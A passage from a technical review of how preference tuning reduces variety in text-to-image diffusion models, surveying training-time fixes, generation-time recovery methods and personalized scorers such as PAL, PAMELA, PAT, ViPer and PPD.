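The proof's failure doesn't count against DRIFT in practice. The same paper argues that, without a KL penalty, the optimum for an ordinary scorer is a collapsed generator. A bonus that left this optimum unchanged might slow the collapse but wouldn't give training a better target. Experiments with λ also suggest a trade-off between reward and variety, because a large weight on the bonus held back the quality score.

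### Different faces in one picture

A single image can lack variety, as when a generator asked for a group of friends gives all of them nearly the same face. DisCo, a method described in the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, compares every pair of faces in a generated image and lowers the reward when they are too similar. According to Liu and colleagues, DisCo raised "Unique Face Accuracy" from below 50% for the baseline to 98.6%.

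DisCo's reward is computed from one image at a time, so it doesn't encourage the model to vary its output between seeds. A generator could give five friends five different faces and then draw the same five people for every prompt. Combining this reward with a group bonus could address repetition both within and between images.

### Aiming for the whole distribution

Another approach is to train the generator to reproduce the reward-weighted distribution, p_base·e^(r/β), including its less common images. This distribution is already the optimum under a KL penalty, so these methods change how training reaches it.

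*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces DAV, a method that alternates between searching for good images and learning from them. At each denoising step, the search generates several possible next states, predicts the finished image from each, and favours the states whose predicted images score higher. Training then makes the generator more likely to follow the denoising paths the search found, and the next search starts with the improved generator.

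DAV measures the mismatch between its target q and the model p with the forward KL divergence, Σ q·log(q/p), which weights each term by the target's probabilities. The usual KL penalty is a reverse divergence, which weights by the model's probabilities. Suppose the target contains photographs and watercolours equally, but the model produces 99% photographs. The forward divergence is 1.61 and the reverse divergence is 0.64. As the watercolours disappear, the forward divergence grows without limit, while the reverse divergence rises only to 0.69. Training on the search results therefore penalises the model more strongly for losing any style that the search finds.

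Even with that incentive, the target can still narrow. Each search begins with the latest generator, so the push toward high scores can compound over successive rounds, as it can when GARDO resets its reference model. A version of DAV that always searched with the original generator failed to raise the aesthetic score, so searching with the updated generator seems necessary for the gains in reward. A variant called DAV-KL adds a penalty for moving away from the original model.

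Lee and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for aesthetics on 40 animal prompts:

| Method | Aesthetic score | LPIPS distance | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

The best comparison at similar reward is between DDPO and DAV-KL. DAV-KL scored slightly higher on aesthetics and lost 0.07 of the base model's LPIPS distance, compared with 0.17 for DDPO. These distances include pairs of images from different prompts, so they don't isolate default variety. The search also makes training compute-intensive, although the finished model can generate images without it.

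Kang and colleagues avoid the search by estimating a soft Q-function, which gives the value of a partly denoised image based on the scores it could lead to:

Q = α·log(average of e^(r/α))

Here α is the weight on the KL penalty. If half the possible finished images score 6 and half score 8, then with α = 1 the value is 7.43, above the plain average of 7. Calculating this value exactly would require finishing the image many times, so the method, SQDF, instead predicts one finished image, scores it, and passes the gradient back through that prediction and a single denoising step. It keeps a KL penalty throughout.

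SQDF gives the reward less weight in early steps but doesn't reduce the KL penalty. With γ = 0.9, a step followed by 49 others would get less than 1% of the reward's full weight. Kang and colleagues justify this discount by arguing that early steps have little influence on the final image. That seems to conflict with the *DiverseGRPO* finding that early steps account for most of the variety. But if they do, the discount could protect variety by reducing the pressure to change layouts in those steps. Removing the discount led to higher aesthetic scores but much less variety and a poorer match to the prompt.

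In one test, every method used a KL penalty and could query the true scorer only a limited number of times. SQDF reached an aesthetic score of 7.87 with a DreamSim distance of 0.53, while SEIKO, which passes gradients through a learned copy of the scorer, reached 7.80 with a distance of 0.24. SEIKO's ImageReward also fell to −1.69, compared with 1.14 for SQDF. Kang and colleagues then varied the KL weight for SQDF, DDPO and DRaFT, and SQDF usually had more variety at the same reward. These results are good evidence that the choice of training method matters even when all of them use a KL penalty.

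SQDF also stores earlier images in a replay buffer and trains on them again, so the model can learn from compositions it now rarely produces. Without the buffer, DreamSim distance fell from 0.58 to 0.56, but the aesthetic score rose from 7.87 to 8.06. The small loss of variety may simply reflect the higher score.

Adjoint Matching and GFlowNet-based tuning also aim for the reward-weighted distribution. Adjoint Matching treats denoising as a control problem and learns to steer the base model toward that distribution. A GFlowNet is a network trained to produce outcomes in proportion to their reward, so an outcome with three times the reward of another should appear three times as often. For image tuning, the reward in this sense is p_base·e^(r/β). Both methods use the scorer's gradient, so unlike DAV, they can't train on a reward that has no gradient, such as file size.

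The DAV, SQDF and DRIFT experiments don't include Adjoint Matching. DRIFT does test Nabla-GFlowNet, and the mixed results suggest that aiming for the right distribution doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore, Nabla-GFlowNet produced more varied images than GRPO with a KL penalty (a DreamSim distance of 0.447 against 0.394) at nearly the same reward. With HPSv2, it reached a higher reward than the penalized GRPO (0.86 against 0.75) but had less variety (0.336 against 0.373).

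### Can a generator game the distance?

A distance measure can reward the wrong kind of variety. DRIFT's bonus uses the average squared distance between images. If four images are placed on a scale from 0 to 1, two copies at each end average 0.67, while four different images spread evenly along the scale average only 0.37. The bonus can therefore favour two extreme compositions over four distinct ones.

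DiverseGRPO's clustering avoids this problem because images already in separate clusters earn no extra reward for being further apart. But if the program always divides a group into a fixed number of clusters, it will split even near-identical portraits, and a slight tilt of the head could earn a bonus.

A diversity bonus can also reward broken images, because they are often far from all the others. DRIFT caps its bonus to reduce this incentive, but if the cap is too low, most images reach it early in training and receive the same bonus.

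Both methods use DreamSim for training and evaluation, so their DreamSim results could overstate the improvement. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRIFT avoided 63% of GRPO's loss in DreamSim distance but only 43% of its loss in CLIP distance. GRPO with a KL penalty showed a similar gap (17% against 3%) without training on DreamSim, so DRIFT's gap isn't clear evidence of gaming. The improvement in CLIP distance suggests at least some of DRIFT's variety is real, though DreamSim builds partly on CLIP embeddings, so the two measures aren't independent. DAV and SQDF don't use LPIPS or DreamSim in training, so their measured variety is harder to game.

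## Can variety be recovered when images are generated?

Tuning may have removed a generator's other compositions completely or only made them rare. In the second case, changes at generation time can recover them, though this sometimes takes a lot of computation. In the earlier example with β = 0.02, the first composition still appeared in about one image in 9,000, so a user would have to generate nearly 27,000 images for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

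Someone who also has the base model can do much better. At the KL optimum, the tuned model gives each image a probability proportional to p_base·e^(r/β). Suppose we combine the two models by making each image's probability proportional to

p_base^γ · p_tuned^(1−γ)

This equals p_base·e^((1−γ)r/β), apart from a constant, so it has the same effect as replacing β with β/(1−γ) in training. With γ = 0.8, a model tuned at β = 0.02 acts like one tuned at β = 0.1. The shares of the three compositions go from 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.99 back to 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

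If tuning had removed a composition completely, its probability would stay at zero for any γ below 1. Practical methods only approximate the formula, because it describes finished images while a generator works on noisy ones.

### Moving from the base model to the tuned one

In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) change γ as the image takes shape. Their method, annealed importance guidance (AIG), runs both networks at every step and averages their predictions:

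prediction = γ·base + (1 − γ)·tuned

γ = 1 − (1 − t)^p

Here t is the noise level, which falls from 1 to 0, and a larger p keeps the base model in charge for longer. Suppose the base model predicts 0.50 for a pixel at every step and the tuned model predicts 0.90. With p = 2, the mixture changes like this:

| Noise level t | Weight on base model | Weight on tuned model | Mixed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
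| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The base model therefore has more influence while the layout forms, and the tuned model has more while texture and colour develop. This could bring back compositions that the tuned model never begins on its own, as long as it can finish them.

Jena and colleagues tested AIG on models that had lost variety through preference tuning. They used DRaFT to tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, once with PickScore and once with HPSv2. With PickScore, AIG kept more variety at a given reward than either a KL penalty or scaled-down weights. With HPSv2, its advantage was smaller. In a study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes comparing sets of nine images, and favoured AIG over the plain tuned model for both diversity and quality.

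AIG also lets a user try a new setting without retraining, by changing p and generating again. With the KL penalty, each new weight took another training run of 32 GPU-hours, and a weight of 10 that worked for SDXL made Stable Diffusion 1.4 break down. However, AIG requires more computation during generation, because each step needs a prediction from both models.

AIG depends on the base model getting the content roughly right. If the base model puts a cup on the wrong side of a plate, the tuned model takes over too late to move it. Jena and colleagues acknowledge this limit and report no significant improvement in how well images match their prompts.

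### Scaling down the tuned weights

A simpler method keeps only part of the change that tuning made:

weights = base weights + α·(tuned weights − base weights)

Setting α to 1 gives the tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the base model. The program does the calculation only once, so generation takes no longer than usual. LoRA makes the calculation especially easy because it stores the change separately.

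Jena and colleagues show that if the loss is a quadratic function near the tuned weights, scaling the change by α is equivalent to training with a penalty for moving the weights. A penalty of strength a gives α = 1/(1 + a), so a penalty of strength 1 would halve the change. The loss of a real network is not quadratic, so α = 0.5 doesn't necessarily recover half the lost variety.

Weight scaling also weakens the tuned model equally at every step, including the late steps, where the polish it adds does little harm to composition. In the PickScore experiments, scaling did about as well as AIG on FID, but it covered less of the base model's range, and the spread of its images differed more from the base model's, especially with SDXL. Jena and colleagues measured spread by comparing how much image features varied along each main direction. Unlike FID, this measure ignores a general shift in style,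 but it penalizes extra spread as well as lost spread.

Weight scaling had one advantage over AIG: its images matched the text slightly better on prompts that asked for photographs, because the tuned models determine AIG's final steps and tended to make photographs look like cartoons.

### Switching models partway

AIG's gradual mixing may not be necessary. In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) start each image with the base model and then switch to the tuned one, which they call combined generation. This method runs only one model per step but requires storing both sets of weights.

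Sorokin and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL with ReFL and generated each image in 40 denoising steps. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the tuned model had to run at least 30 of those steps to produce high-quality images, which left at most ten for the base model. They suggest that ordinary ReFL trains the model to make many of its improvements early in denoising, even though the gradient passes through only one late step.

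A training method, also called ImageReFL, therefore concentrates the improvements in the late steps. It adds noise to a real photograph, has the model finish the picture, and trains the model to raise the result's score. It also uses ordinary denoising training to limit overfitting, and every fourth update uses standard ReFL. After this training, Stable Diffusion 1.5 needed only ten tuned steps and SDXL only five.

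The following results are for training with HPSv2.1. The variety score is the average distance between images from the same prompt in the features of DINO, an image-recognition network:

| Generator and method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP score | DINO distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, ReFL | 37.80 | 22.07 | 1.163 | 29.81 | 0.172 |
| SD 1.5, ReFL with AIG | 36.07 | 21.89 | 1.024 | 29.56 | 0.231 |
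| SD 1.5, combined generation | 36.83 | 22.00 | 1.070 | 30.10 | 0.220 |
| SD 1.5, ImageReFL | 37.00 | 22.05 | 1.178 | 30.37 | 0.220 |
| SDXL, ReFL | 39.31 | 22.96 | 1.475 | 31.96 | 0.153 |
| SDXL, ReFL with AIG | 37.48 | 23.00 | 1.295 | 31.86 | 0.233 |
| SDXL, combined generation | 37.02 | 23.25 | 1.445 | 33.69 | 0.232 |
| SDXL, ImageReFL | 37.00 | 23.54 | 1.519 | 33.59 | 0.212 |

Combined generation raised variety by 28% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 51% for SDXL without retraining. For SDXL, the score that training had optimized fell the most. ImageReward fell only slightly, and PickScore and the CLIP score rose.

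On SDXL, AIG and combined generation produced almost equally varied images, but combined generation did better on every score except HPSv2.1. An abrupt switch can therefore work at least as well as a gradual one. Jena and colleagues had suggested such a schedule for AIG but left it for future work.

Sorokin and colleagues didn't include the untuned models in these results, so we can see how much variety each method added but not what share of the loss it recovered. They also used guidance with the base model but not with the tuned one. The guided early steps may explain part of the better prompt match, but they are less likely to explain the greater variety, because guidance usually reduces it.

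Twenty people compared images from ImageReFL and ordinary ReFL in four set-ups, and they chose ImageReFL as more diverse in 69% to 77% of comparisons. They also chose it as more attractive about 70% of the time in three set-ups, but only 46% of the time for Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with HPSv2.1. This is good evidence that a tuned model can finish a wider range of compositions than it produces by itself.

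### Loosening the prompt's hold

Many users have only the tuned model, so they need methods that work without its base. Condition-annealed sampling (CADS) adds noise to the prompt's embedding e at the start of generation and removes it gradually:

noisy embedding = √w·e + η·√(1 − w)·n

Here n is random noise and η sets its strength. If w is 0.36 in an early step and η is 1, the embedding has 60% of its normal strength and the noise has 80% of its full strength. By the end, w is 1 and the model receives the prompt without added noise. Different noise in the early steps can lead to different layouts, and the clean prompt then guides the details.

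In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, CADS raised DreamSim distance by only 4% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, while the rescaled PickScore fell by 12% and 9%. The diversity results for CADS are identical in the PickScore and HPSv2 comparisons, which suggests that Liu and colleagues applied it only to the untuned models.

In a more relevant test from the same paper, Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore and then added similar noise to the prompt during generation, which produced no noticeable gain in variety. Adding the noise during training increased variety, even when they left it out during generation. Stronger or differently timed noise might work better, but a gain on a base model doesn't guarantee one after tuning.

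Another way to weaken the prompt's influence is to change when guidance applies. A program can leave guidance off in the noisiest steps, when the layout forms, and turn it on later to make the image match the prompt more closely. This saves computation because unguided steps need only one prediction. But if the prompt has less influence on the layout, the image may leave out something the user asked for.

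Guidance scheduling can't undo changes in the weights. If tuning has taught the model to produce images that look guided even without guidance, as happened during the development of Krea 2, turning guidance off for some steps may make little difference.

### Choosing and changing the starting noise

A program can also generate many images and show the user only a varied selection. This works when the missing images are uncommon but not extremely rare. A set of 64 images has a 47% chance of including a composition that the model produces 1% of the time, but only a 6% chance of including one that it produces 0.1% of the time.

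Particle guidance generates a batch of images together. At each denoising step, it adds a correction that makes the images less alike, with a stronger correction for more similar pairs. This avoids discarding images, but too strong a correction can spoil them.

According to Harrington and colleagues, an efficient selection method by Parmar and colleagues had already outperformed both particle guidance and CADS. It starts with 64 candidates and uses partly finished images to predict which four will make the best set. Harrington and colleagues instead adjust the starting noise, as ReNO does, but for four images at once. The adjustments aim to increase

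λ_q·(average quality) + λ_d·(diversity of the set) − λ_r·(penalty for unusual noise)

The penalty keeps the noise close to the strength that the generator expects. The measure of diversity is a determinant of the similarities between the images, which is zero if any two are identical. People preferred sets made with this measure to sets made with an average pairwise distance, which one very different image can raise by itself.

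Their analysis also suggested a much cheaper change. The adjustments mainly altered broad patterns in the noise, so Harrington and colleagues tried starting with "pink" noise, in which broad patterns are slightly stronger than fine ones. These are the results for both methods, alone and together:

| Starting noise | SDXL-Turbo: DreamSim distance | HPSv2 | FLUX.1 [schnell]: DreamSim distance | HPSv2 |
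|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.262 | 0.284 | 0.307 | 0.304 |
| Pink | 0.296 | 0.285 | 0.362 | 0.297 |
| Selected from 64 | 0.336 | 0.273 | 0.413 | 0.296 |
| Optimized | 0.457 | 0.292 | 0.446 | 0.293 |
| Pink, then optimized | 0.474 | 0.288 | 0.495 | 0.279 |

Pink noise raised variety by 13% and 18% with almost no extra computation, while optimization raised it by 74% and 45%. HPSv2 was part of the optimization's objective, so it isn't an independent check on quality. Relying on HPSv2 also brings in its biases, including the racial bias that Abdel Magid and colleagues found.

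Harrington and colleagues report that optimization produced more variety than selection in less time, taking 2.07 seconds compared with 11.20. But only optimization started with pink noise in that comparison. When both methods started with it, optimization needed 12 rounds instead of six, or about 4.1 seconds.

These times are for generators that finish an image in very few steps. Adjusting noise through a long denoising process takes much more computing time. Jena and colleagues estimated that DOODL, which optimizes noise to raise a score, would need about 775 GPU-hours for a set of roughly 1,600 prompts, or nearly half an hour per image. AIG would need less than 30 minutes for the whole set.

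*Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (2025) uses less computation by making the noise inputs differ before generation begins. It reports the best balance of quality and diversity among the methods it compared. Coarsening the noise to a width of 16 hardly affected the results, but a width of 4 made them clearly worse. This suggests that broad patterns in the noise matter more than fine ones.

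Harrington and colleagues tested distilled generators, so their results don't show how well noise optimization works after preference tuning. A tuned model might still produce a profile view from some starting noise, but small adjustments may never reach that noise if nearly all the noise around it leads to a frontal view. Running the method on the same generator before and after tuning would show how much of the lost variety it can recover.

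### Rewriting prompts and changing settings

Rewriting the prompt can recover variety that a model still produces when the prompt specifies it. If someone asks for four pictures of a baker, a language model could write four prompts, one each for a close-up at dawn, a wide view of a busy kitchen, a charcoal sketch and a portrait from the side. This adds little computation, but the images contain details the user never asked for.

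The rewriter has to produce a different prompt for each image, because a single long prompt isn't enough. When Harrington and colleagues gave FLUX.1 [schnell] prompts that averaged 67 words, the images for each prompt were still very similar. Optimizing the noise made them more varied.

Rewriting also works only if the generator follows the new details, and some of the tuned models that Chen and colleagues tested ignored them. Other differences, such as the exact arrangement of objects, are hard to describe in words.

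Midjourney offers three settings that affect variety or style. Chaos makes the images in a batch differ more, weird favours unusual looks, and stylize controls how strongly Midjourney applies its own aesthetic. Lowering stylize resembles scaling down tuned weights, but Midjourney could achieve the same effect by changing the guidance or the prompt. Users can still measure what the settings do by running the same prompts at several values and comparing how varied the images are and how well they match the text.

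## Can models of individual taste replace a single aesthetic?

As Krea's researchers argue, a scorer trained on a mixture of tastes can favour a picture that nobody likes best. To see how far tuning could take this, suppose half of a generator's users love style A and the other half love style B, while everyone finds style C acceptable:

| | Style A | Style B | Style C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fans | 10 | 0 | 6 |
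| B fans | 0 | 10 | 6 |

Suppose also that people choose between two styles according to the formula that scorers use, with these values as the scores. A fans then choose C over A 1.8% of the time, while B fans do so 99.8% of the time. Overall, C beats A in 50.8% of comparisons and beats B equally often, while A and B tie.

A single scorer fitted to these choices gives A and B the same score and C a score 0.031 higher. Tuning can amplify this small gap. If the base model produces the three styles equally often, C's share rises to 41% when β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.1. When β is 0.01, C becomes 22 times as common as A and makes up 92% of the output.

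As before, the compromise wins only if people like it enough. If everyone gave C a 4 instead of a 6, tuning would leave A and B with 49% each.

Pooling also makes people look less predictable than they are. A scorer that always picks C over A is right 50.8% of the time, while one that takes into account whether each person is an A fan or a B fan is right 99% of the time.

### Scorers that know the user

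*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) represents each person's taste as an ideal point and assumes that people prefer images closer to their own point. It learns a few typical points, or prototypes, and places each user at a weighted average of them. For example, on a scale from cool colours (0) to warm ones (1), two prototypes might sit at 0.2 and 0.8. A user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal point of 0.35, and so prefers an image at 0.3 to one at 0.7. For a new user, PAL keeps the prototypes fixed and learns only the weights, which takes fewer choices from the user than training a new scorer.

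*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) presents PAMELA, a predictor that combines the image and prompt with the user's demographic details and a list of numbers learned from that user's past ratings. For a new user, it uses ratings of 15 images to find the five training users with the most similar taste, then averages their numbers, giving more weight to closer matches. Its developers collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images, with 15 people rating each image.

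Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, started with 512 visual attributes, such as art styles and colour palettes, and compressed them into 50 dimensions. Their method, PAT, rates every image on these dimensions and gives each user a personal set of weights:

score = λ₁·s₁ + λ₂·s₂ + … + λ₅₀·s₅₀

Here s is the image's rating on a dimension and λ is the user's weight for that dimension. Suppose a user's weights were 2 for muted colour and −1 for symmetry. An image rated 0.6 for muted colour and 0.2 for symmetry would score 1.0, while one rated 0.1 and 0.7 would score −0.5. Because some users have few recorded choices, PAT splits each weight into a part shared by all users and a personal deviation, and penalizes large deviations. This keeps those users' weights close to the average.

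The main accuracy results, for predicting which of two images a user prefers, are:

| Method | Test | Personalized scorer | Single scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Simulated users with two colour preferences | 95.2% | 75.4% |
| PAL | Pick-a-Pic v1, real users | 71.1% | 71.9% (PickScore) |
| PAL | Pick-a-Pic v2, pairs not in PickScore's training data | 70.0% | 68.0% (PickScore) |
| PAMELA | 27 new users | 66.3% | 64.3% (HPSv3) |
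| PAT | Pick-a-Pic users with 31 to 60 training pairs | 77.1% | 69.3% (PAT with shared weights) |

PAL's test with simulated users shows that it can separate clearly different tastes. Its results on real choices are weaker evidence of personalization, because PAL could beat existing scorers even with one prototype, which gives everyone the same taste. PAMELA's two-point lead over HPSv3 is also hard to attribute to personalization, because PAMELA trained on ratings of similar images and might have beaten HPSv3 without any information about the user.

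A better test uses pairs of images that people disagreed on, where a scorer that gives everyone the same answer should be right about half the time. PAMELA was right 61.4% of the time for users in its training data and 55.2% for new ones. It therefore learned something about the tastes of the users it was trained on, but not much about those of new users. Many pairs in the full test were near-ties, and accuracy rose to nearly 80% when Maerten and colleagues left those out.

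PAT's eight-point gain is the largest on real users, and the comparison is fair because only the weights differ. Bai and colleagues tested PAT on 631 users, each with 50 pairs kept out of training. But these users were unusually active, and the full method also used their training choices to improve the shared ratings. With those ratings fixed, personal weights reached 74.7%, against 65.1% for one set of weights for everyone.

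Chen, Rege and colleagues found 12,487 Pick-a-Pic training pairs that several people had judged, and those people agreed on 94% of them, so it is surprising that personal weights help so much on this dataset. The shared pairs may have been unusually easy, or PAT may have learned something besides taste. Pick-a-Pic v2 has about 14 pairs for every prompt. If a user's training and test pairs came from the same prompts, the weights could partly reflect what made a good picture for those prompts. Testing on entirely new prompts would show whether they do.

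### From a profile to a picture

*ViPer* (Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024) starts with comments instead of choices. A user looks at 8 to 20 images and explains what they like or dislike about each. A vision-language model then turns the comments into two lists of attributes, such as "gloomy" or "vibrant colours". Salehi and colleagues trained this model on comments that GPT-4 wrote for 5,000 simulated users.

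The program converts both lists into embeddings and changes the prompt's embedding:

new prompt = prompt + s·(liked − disliked)

If one number in the prompt's embedding is 0.2, and the corresponding numbers for the liked and disliked lists are 0.6 and 0.1, setting s to 0.5 changes the prompt's number to 0.45. The program also uses the two lists in guidance. Users control s with a slider, and at 0 they get the ordinary generator. The method doesn't require further training of the generator.

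In a study of 20 people, each participant saw eight images at a time, only one of which ViPer had personalized for them. When the other seven came from the ordinary generator, participants ranked their own image first 86.1% of the time. When ViPer had personalized the other seven for different people, the figure was 65.4%, compared with 12.5% by chance. The second result is strong evidence that ViPer matches individual taste, though the sample was small.

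Comments can explain a choice that a vote leaves ambiguous. Someone who rejects a blue pixel-art picture may dislike the pixel style but love the color. But Dang and colleagues caution that people can't always describe their taste accurately, and may give answers that sound acceptable.

*Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces PPD, a method that learns from users' choices. A vision-language model summarizes four of a user's past comparisons as an embedding. The generator receives this embedding through added layers, and DPO trains only those layers. The loss is the same as in Diffusion-DPO, except that the tuned model also receives the user's embedding. One generator can therefore serve everyone, and a new user needs to provide only four comparisons.

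Dang and colleagues trained PPD on Pick-a-Pic v2, which has about 800,000 pairs from 5,000 users. They used GPT-4o to predict which images each user would prefer, and it picked PPD's in 83% of comparisons for 277 users from the training data and 78% for 192 new users. (The preprint's abstract gives an average of 76%.) In a separate check, GPT-4o's predictions matched users' real choices 83% of the time.

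These win rates compare PPD with Stable Cascade before any preference tuning, so ordinary DPO might have achieved much of the same gain. The comparison with ordinary DPO used three simulated users, each of whom followed one automatic score. For the user who followed the aesthetic score, the average was 5.33 for the base model, 5.46 for ordinary DPO, 5.92 for PPD and 6.42 for a separate model trained only on that user's choices. Across the three users, PPD's single shared generator achieved between 54% and 77% of the separate models' gains.

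*PIPE*, a successor to PPD, describes each user as a weighted mixture of basic user types, much as PAL does, and feeds that mixture to the generator. It reports a 63.2% win rate against PPD. PAT adjusts the starting noise, as ReNO does, to raise the user's personal score. Its images won 63% of comparisons with the generator's ordinary output.

Images optimized for one person may simply be better for everyone, so the most informative comparison is with images optimized for somebody else. Maerten and colleagues made this comparison by having a language model rewrite prompts and keeping the versions that PAMELA scored highest for each of six users. They collected 7,650 comparisons and converted them into Elo ratings:

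| Images | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Optimized for the viewer with PAMELA | 1065 |
| Optimized for another user with PAMELA | 1038 |
| Not optimized | 1016 |
| Optimized with HPSv3 | 959 |
| Optimized with Q-Align, a quality scorer | 922 |

Images optimized for the viewer led the unoptimized images by 49 points, which means winning about 57% of comparisons. Images optimized for somebody else led by 22 points, nearly half as much. Matching the viewer therefore added 27 points, equivalent to winning 54% of comparisons. All six users were in the training data, and the benefit would probably be smaller for new users. The low ratings for HPSv3 and Q-Align suggest that replacing a poor general scorer may matter more than personalizing a good one.

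Users could also choose the mix of rewards and the strength of tuning themselves. *Diffusion Blend* makes this possible at generation time by combining models tuned for different rewards. Such a choice would give them some of the control that Guo and colleagues call for.

### Midjourney's personalization

Midjourney introduced personalization because prompts leave much of an image unspecified. Its algorithms had been filling those gaps based on the combined preferences of its community, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images in your preferred style*. Personalization fills them based on one user's ratings instead.

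Midjourney users build a taste profile by picking their favourites from pairs of images, then apply it by adding `--p` to a prompt. According to Midjourney, the stylize setting, which runs from 0 to 1000 with a default of 100, controls how strongly the profile applies. Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards* says that a profile needs 40 ratings to start and should be fairly stable by 200, although 2,000 will still improve it. Users can keep several profiles, share them through codes, or upload images to a moodboard to influence the output. For version 7, users have to set up a profile first, according to *How do I enable Personalization?*, a help page for niji・journey, the anime generator that Midjourney makes with the company Spellbrush.

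None of this shows whether Midjourney trains a personal scorer, an embedding or something else, and the public evidence about the effect of personalization is mostly anecdotal. Tom's Guide's *I just tried Midjourney's new 'Personalize' feature* found little difference in most cases, especially for light users. Gwern made 5,445 ratings and found that the feature helped counter the usual "Midjourney look" of many colours and single centred figures, but noticed little improvement after about 400 ratings. Another user in the same discussion had rated about 2,000 images and thought the profile captured a taste for narrative detail that was hard to put into words.

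Gwern blamed the choice of pairs for the slow progress. If someone picks an abstract painting over a photograph of a swimsuit model, the reason could be the subject, the medium or the colours. Many choices were also easy to predict. A comparison provides one bit of information when both answers are equally likely, but less than 0.29 bits when the answer is 95% predictable. Pairs of similar images that differed in one aesthetic quality would provide more information per rating. Gwern appears to have tested an older version, and Midjourney says its newer profiles take as little as a fifth of the work.

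A person's ratings may not fully reflect their taste. After many comparisons, Gwern had to make an effort not to keep choosing the glossy but unoriginal picture. A profile built from quick choices by a tired rater could move back toward the average taste it was supposed to replace.

### Too few choices from too few people

Most users provide little data. Dang and colleagues had to leave out 824 Pick-a-Pic users who had made fewer than four comparisons. In simulations, PAL with several prototypes did worse than a model of a single shared taste when each user had supplied too few choices. Pulling such users toward the average, as PAT does, makes predictions more reliable, but users with the least data then get the least personalization.

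The people who supply the data also limit whose taste a method can represent. PAL's weights must be nonnegative and add up to 1, so in the example with prototypes at 0.2 and 0.8, a user whose real ideal is 0.05 can be placed no closer than 0.2. PAMELA has a similar limit because it models new users from existing ones. PAT's weights can take any value, but its dimensions come from a fixed list of attributes.

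Guo and colleagues point out that nearly 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40. When Maerten and colleagues used PAMELA to optimize images for different age groups, the images for younger users were more saturated. This suggests that an apparently general liking for strong colour may partly reflect younger people's taste. But the evidence comes from the predictor's output, and using age as a stand-in for individual taste could give the wrong pictures to a young person who likes muted colours.

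Data collection can also remove differences in taste, as it did for HPSv3. ImageReward's developers used agreement with the researchers as a criterion for hiring annotators, according to Chen, Rege and colleagues.

### Variety between users and within one user's results

Personalization can make images differ more between users while making each user's own images more repetitive. In PPD, the optimum has the same form as in ordinary tuning, but with each user's own reward. With β = 0.01, each user would get their preferred style, A or B, almost every time, even though the service as a whole would produce the two equally often.

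PAMELA's results show how this could happen. Maerten and colleagues ran the prompt optimization twice for the same user, starting from a description of houseplants against raw concrete walls. Both runs added a "mystical forest". For another user, both runs produced warm, golden light. They interpret this consistency as evidence of real preferences, and it may be, but if a user gets golden light whatever they ask for, their images still share a single aesthetic, even if it is a personal one. The forest also changed the content of the picture without the user asking for it.

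Several profiles per user or a varied moodboard could help keep one user's images varied, since people want different things for different projects. A personal diversity bonus could also help. But the main results for ViPer, PPD and PAMELA measure whether people, or a model standing in for them, prefer the images, not how much one user's images differ.

Variety between users isn't guaranteed either. *Premier* (2026), which learns an embedding for each user, reports that the most direct way of training led to similar images for different users. A full test would therefore measure, for each prompt, how much images vary both across seeds for the same user and across users for the same seed.

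Default variety can also do part of personalization's job. Suppose the generator makes four images and the user keeps the best one. With the values from the first example and β = 0.01, the average user gets:

| Generator | Value of one image | Value of the best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, equal shares of A, B and C | 5.3 | 9.1 |
| Tuned on pooled choices | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Tuned to the user's own taste | 10 | 10 |

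Tuning on pooled choices improves the average single image but makes a set of four much less useful, because most sets contain only style C. Personalization does best if the system knows the user's taste, but if it mistakes an A fan for a B fan, all four images are useless to that person. The system would have to identify more than 91% of users correctly to beat four images from the base model.

The example leaves out any quality gained from tuning, which would favour the tuned models. Still, it supports Gwern's suggestion that developers should optimize for the best image in a batch instead of the average one. That objective would reward a generator for including both A and B, even without information about the user.
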